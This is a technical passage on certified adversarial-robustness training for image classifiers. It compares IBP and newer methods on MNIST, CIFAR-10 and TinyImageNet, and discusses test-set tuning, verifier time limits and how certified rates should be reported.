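| Setting | IBP, published | Best newer method, published | Lead | IBP, CTBENCH | Best newer method, CTBENCH | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.39% | 0.44 | 98.26% | 98.52% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% | 93.95% | 0.15 |
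| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

Treating the methods equally removed about 70% of the recent methods' lead on MNIST at epsilon 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most of the lead remained at the small epsilons on photographs. In their abstract, Mao and colleagues report a significant drop in the claimed advantage of recent methods, but they limit this finding to large epsilons only in the main text.

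Mao and colleagues report that, for MNIST at 0.3, the relative gap in verified error between IBP and its best rival shrank from 8.15% in published results to 2.48% in CTBENCH. IBP's published verified error of 6.90% is 8.15% larger than the rival's 6.38%, a difference of 52 images in 10,000. The CTBENCH difference of 15 images may be chance, because over three training runs with different random seeds, IBP's certified accuracy averaged 93.82% and the same rival's 93.90%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Mao and colleagues add that the published rates are usually the best of three runs, whereas the main CTBENCH rates come from a single run with a fixed seed.

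Better tuning and better code both contributed to the gains, but their effects are hard to separate because the code repairs made new settings possible. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the new program gave 93.18% with the published settings, close to the published 93.10%. Tuning raised this to 93.80%, so it accounts for most of the improvement, at least in this case.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

CTBENCH still represents each method by one network per setting, but a method can produce many networks, and the weight on its IBP loss can determine whether it appears to win. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that are not dominated by any of its others.

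The study tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. Each run began with ten random combinations of settings. A statistical model then predicted which combinations would extend the front the most, and the search tried those next. The settings included the optimizer, the learning rate, the weight on the clean loss, the length of the gradual increase in epsilon and the training epsilon.

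Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN only on the networks on the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If a front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly equal results and verified one from each group.

For IBP at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the quick bounds ranked the networks on the front in the same order as complete verification. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.33, though this comes from just ten networks. The search may therefore have missed some MTL-IBP networks that complete verification would have ranked higher.

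When Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts of all four methods for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. SABR generally did better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better among those with lower clean accuracy. The IBP front runs from a network with 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy to one with 50.98% and 35.35%. Neither network dominates the other, but a table with a single row for IBP would leave one of them out.

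The search also showed that some methods in CTBENCH were undertuned. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, CTBENCH reports 67.60% clean accuracy and 57.11% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found a network with 76.33% clean accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy. They credit much of the improvement in the older methods to a gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues had used this shift in 2018, but later researchers dropped it. Kaulen and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP without a shortcut that CTBENCH uses to save computation, so tuning may not explain the whole gain.

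### Certified rates in 2026

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first row shows the 2018 networks of Gowal and colleagues. The next four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, these rows show the network with the highest certified accuracy on each front. For MNIST, they show a network that Kaulen and colleagues picked for comparison with earlier work. The last row shows AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues.

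| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 98.34% / 91.95% | 70.16% / 50.02% | 49.49% / 32.04% | not tested |
| IBP, retuned | 98.52% / 94.00% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94% / 93.25% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 49.73% / 34.78% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 98.75% / 93.55% | 79.90% / 64.49% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
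| MTL-IBP | 98.66% / 93.73% | 79.10% / 64.61% | 51.87% / 35.74% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 98.85% / 93.98% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every well-tuned method certifies about 35% of the test images, up from 32% in 2018, and plain IBP is within half a percentage point of the best. The 35% figure applies to ReLU networks trained with IBP and is not a general limit on certification, since SortNet certifies a higher percentage. The methods also perform similarly on MNIST at 0.3, where all of them certify about 94%, and Kaulen and colleagues think IBP-based training has probably reached its limit there.

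Progress has been much greater at 2/255. The best methods certify about 64.5% to 65% of the images, up from 50% in 2018, and their clean accuracy is about nine points higher. Retuned IBP certifies only 56%, so the newer losses clearly help here.

The last two rows show how quickly claims based on quoted rates can go out of date. Melis and colleagues concluded that AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in every setting they tested. They took most of the rates for competing methods from CTBENCH, and the retuned rates appeared at about the same time as their paper. On TinyImageNet, the retuned SABR network has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT, and MTL-IBP certifies almost 2.5 points more. On MNIST at 0.3, plain IBP matches AD-CERT.

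AD-CERT still leads by 0.47 points at 2/255 and by 0.10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant because the standard deviation across three random seeds reached that size, so neither lead is significant by their rule. AD-CERT might also improve with a 300-trial search, so the comparison does not show that it is a worse method.

### Tuning on the test set

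All the retuned rates above are probably somewhat too high, because the hyperparameters were chosen by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues note that this practice is common in the field and cite CTBENCH as an example. They call it "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments to keep their rates comparable with earlier ones.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. Networks tuned on the test set dominated every network on the new fronts at 2/255 and most of them at 8/255. The researchers conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

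This effect is in the expected direction, but its size is harder to interpret because setting aside a fifth of the training images leaves fewer to learn from. That could also worsen the fronts, unless the final networks were retrained on all 50,000.

Tuning on the test set also undermines the statistical guarantee for new images. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for one network and 10,000 fresh images. If researchers choose the best of 300 networks, the inequality has to hold for all 300 at once, and the margin at 95% confidence becomes

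$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 300 / 0.05)}{2 \cdot 10{,}000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. Even this assumes that someone fixed the 300 networks in advance. An automatic search chooses later settings by looking at earlier results on the same images, so the assumption fails.

*BernBRS* (2026), a November paper on networks built from Bernstein polynomials, uses test images to set the training epsilon in some of its image experiments. After each pass through the data, epsilon grows by 25% if the network's certified accuracy on the first 2,000 test images is at least 80%, and shrinks by 20% otherwise. The researchers then keep the version from the eligible pass with the best test accuracy. Any accuracy measured on those test images will tend to be too high.

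The remedy is to tune on a held-out part of the training set and use the test set only at the end. For CIFAR-10, this leaves fewer images for training but requires no extra verification.

### Verification hours and time limits

Kaulen and colleagues also checked whether a limit of 1,000 seconds per image is necessary. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds was enough to identify most of the networks on the fronts. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 for the MTL-IBP front and from 1,585 to 227 for the SABR front.

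They describe this as a more than tenfold reduction, but their own figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0. TinyImageNet needed a 250-second limit, which saved less, cutting the time from 208 hours to 119 for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 for SABR.

The shorter limit of 100 seconds per image also lowered the networks' certified accuracy, because some proofs take longer. Rates measured with this limit are therefore not directly comparable to rates measured with 1,000 seconds per image.

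### Unproved inputs and new inputs

Verified error includes undecided inputs, but it is often misread as the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed.

*Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial for the ART software library, invites this reading. It introduces IBP as a way to "determine if a datapoint could have its class changed", although a failed IBP check doesn't settle whether it could. The tutorial soon explains that the method is sound but incomplete. It also attributes the very low "certified score" of its example network to the imprecision of intervals and mentions that a tighter method would certify more, but a reader who copies only the score loses that explanation.

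The MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* from MathWorks labels each image "verified", "violated" or "unproven". In one example from its documentation, with 500 handwritten digits, 38 are verified, none are violated and 462 are unproven. The verified error is 92.4%, but the function did not show that any of these images is vulnerable. In another example, with a different network and 20 images, 4 are verified, 13 are violated and 3 are unproven, so the true robust error on those images is between 65% and 80%.

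*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods for neural networks, states that a local robustness guarantee applies only to the verified sample and does not extend to other samples in the dataset. For new inputs, a certified accuracy of 35% only estimates how often a correct answer will come with a proof, though people may take it as a promise about each input.

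The 35% rate is also an average over images, some of which are evidently much harder to certify than others, whatever the training method. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks succeeded on each CIFAR-10 test image at 8/255. All six succeeded on 2,268 images, and all six failed on 5,206. If the networks had succeeded and failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. A user whose inputs mostly resemble the hard images will see a far lower rate than the published one.

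### Rates measured in different ways

Comparisons of certified rates are most likely to mislead when the verifiers differ in strength, as with the MTL-IBP network that had a rate of 0% under one verifier and 63.24% under another. But strong verifiers with long time limits may agree closely. When Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images. This makes Melis and colleagues' comparison of their α,β-CROWN rates with MN-BaB rates from CTBENCH less worrying, although nobody has tested that pair of verifiers on the same networks.

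*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, handles this problem well. For the MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues at 0.1, it quotes the 2.92% verified error from the IBP check instead of the lower one from the exact solver, and gives fairness as the reason in a footnote.

Copying rates from one paper to another can also introduce errors. For SABR on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues quote a published certified accuracy of 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues quote 92.98% from the same paper. Both list 92.98% for CROWN-IBP, so Kaulen and colleagues may have copied the wrong figure.

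The same radius can cover very different sets of inputs under different norms. On pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1 is too small to allow a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image. Mao and colleagues call an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 typical in work on randomized smoothing. A certified rate at that radius can't be usefully compared with any of the rates for IBP.

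Within one norm, certified accuracy can fall steeply as epsilon grows. For one smoothed network that Mao and colleagues cite, it falls from 51.98% at 2/255 to 8.96% at 8/255. A mistyped epsilon can therefore greatly change what a result means. In the MathWorks example with 38 verified digits, the text gives the permitted change as 0.01 per pixel, but the code sets it to 0.1. Another example uses the same pretrained network with an epsilon of 0.01 and verifies 493 of 500 digits. That example also uses a tighter verifier, but the default verifier proved all ten images in a third example at 0.01, so most of the difference probably comes from the epsilon.

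Pixel scaling causes a similar problem. Both re-evaluations normalize CIFAR-10 images by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation $s$, so epsilon must be divided by $s$ too. If $s$ were 0.25, an epsilon of 8/255 would become about 0.125. Someone who forgot to rescale epsilon would verify a ball with a quarter of the intended radius and report a verified error rate that is too low.

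ISO/IEC sets three conditions for an accurate comparison of this kind: the networks perform the same task, and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. None of them covers the verifier or its time limit. That is reasonable for a proved or refuted property, since its truth does not depend on the tool. But a certified rate also depends on the number of inconclusive cases, which changes with the tool, so a fair comparison of rates also requires the same verifier and time limit.

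### Denominators and missing clean error

Certified accuracy is a share of all images, and the rate looks much higher when it is computed over only the correctly classified ones. The retuned IBP network at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.35%, but it certifies 69% of the images it classifies correctly.

Confusing the certified rate among correctly classified images with the rate among all test images can hide real differences between networks. At 2/255, the retuned MTL-IBP network certifies 81.7% of the images it classifies correctly, and the IBP network certifies 80.9%. Of all test images, they certify 64.61% and 55.99%. The first gap is small only because that rate excludes images a network misclassifies when they are unaltered, and the IBP network misclassifies more of them. The two rates are easy to confuse because verification often starts from correctly classified images. The ISO/IEC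 standard's example of local robustness, for instance, begins with an image that the network correctly classifies as a car.

Reports that leave out clean error can make a trade-off look like progress. In CTBENCH, the certified accuracy of SABR at 2/255 rose from the published 62.84% to 63.61%, but its clean accuracy fell from 79.24% to 77.86%. Kaulen and colleagues later found a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. Readers also need to know the number of classes, since a certified accuracy of 30% is much more impressive with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet than with the ten of CIFAR-10.

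### Training epsilon and test epsilon

Researchers often train at one epsilon and verify at another, and a certified rate applies only to the epsilon used in verification. All the CTBENCH networks for MNIST at 0.1 were trained at 0.2, but their certificates cover only changes of up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the SABR network in CTBENCH for 2/255 was trained at 3/255, and the retuned IBP network with a certified accuracy of 35.35% at 8/255 was trained at about 11.7/255.

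The training epsilon can also be smaller than the target, as small as a hundredth of it under the adaptive rule in *BernBRS*. Reporting the target as the training epsilon would misdescribe such a network. The CROWN-IBP paper avoids this confusion by listing the two values separately, for example 2.2/255 for training and 2/255 for testing.

### What a report should state

A certified rate needs the following details beside it:

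- the dataset, the number of test images and whether they played any part in tuning
- the network, the training method, the training epsilon and the number of training runs behind the result
- the norm, the test epsilon and the pixel scale
- the verifier and its time limit per image
- clean, attack and verified error as shares of the same full test set, with the attack named
- the number of undecided images and how they were counted

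For the IBP network in CTBENCH, one sentence can hold all of this:

A seven-layer convolutional ReLU network from a single IBP training run at 8/255 has a clean error of 51.49% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which were also used for tuning. For $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1, its attack error is 64.52% under PGD and a branch-and-bound attack. Its verified error for the same changes is 64.72% under IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BaB, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verified error includes the 20 images that remained undecided.
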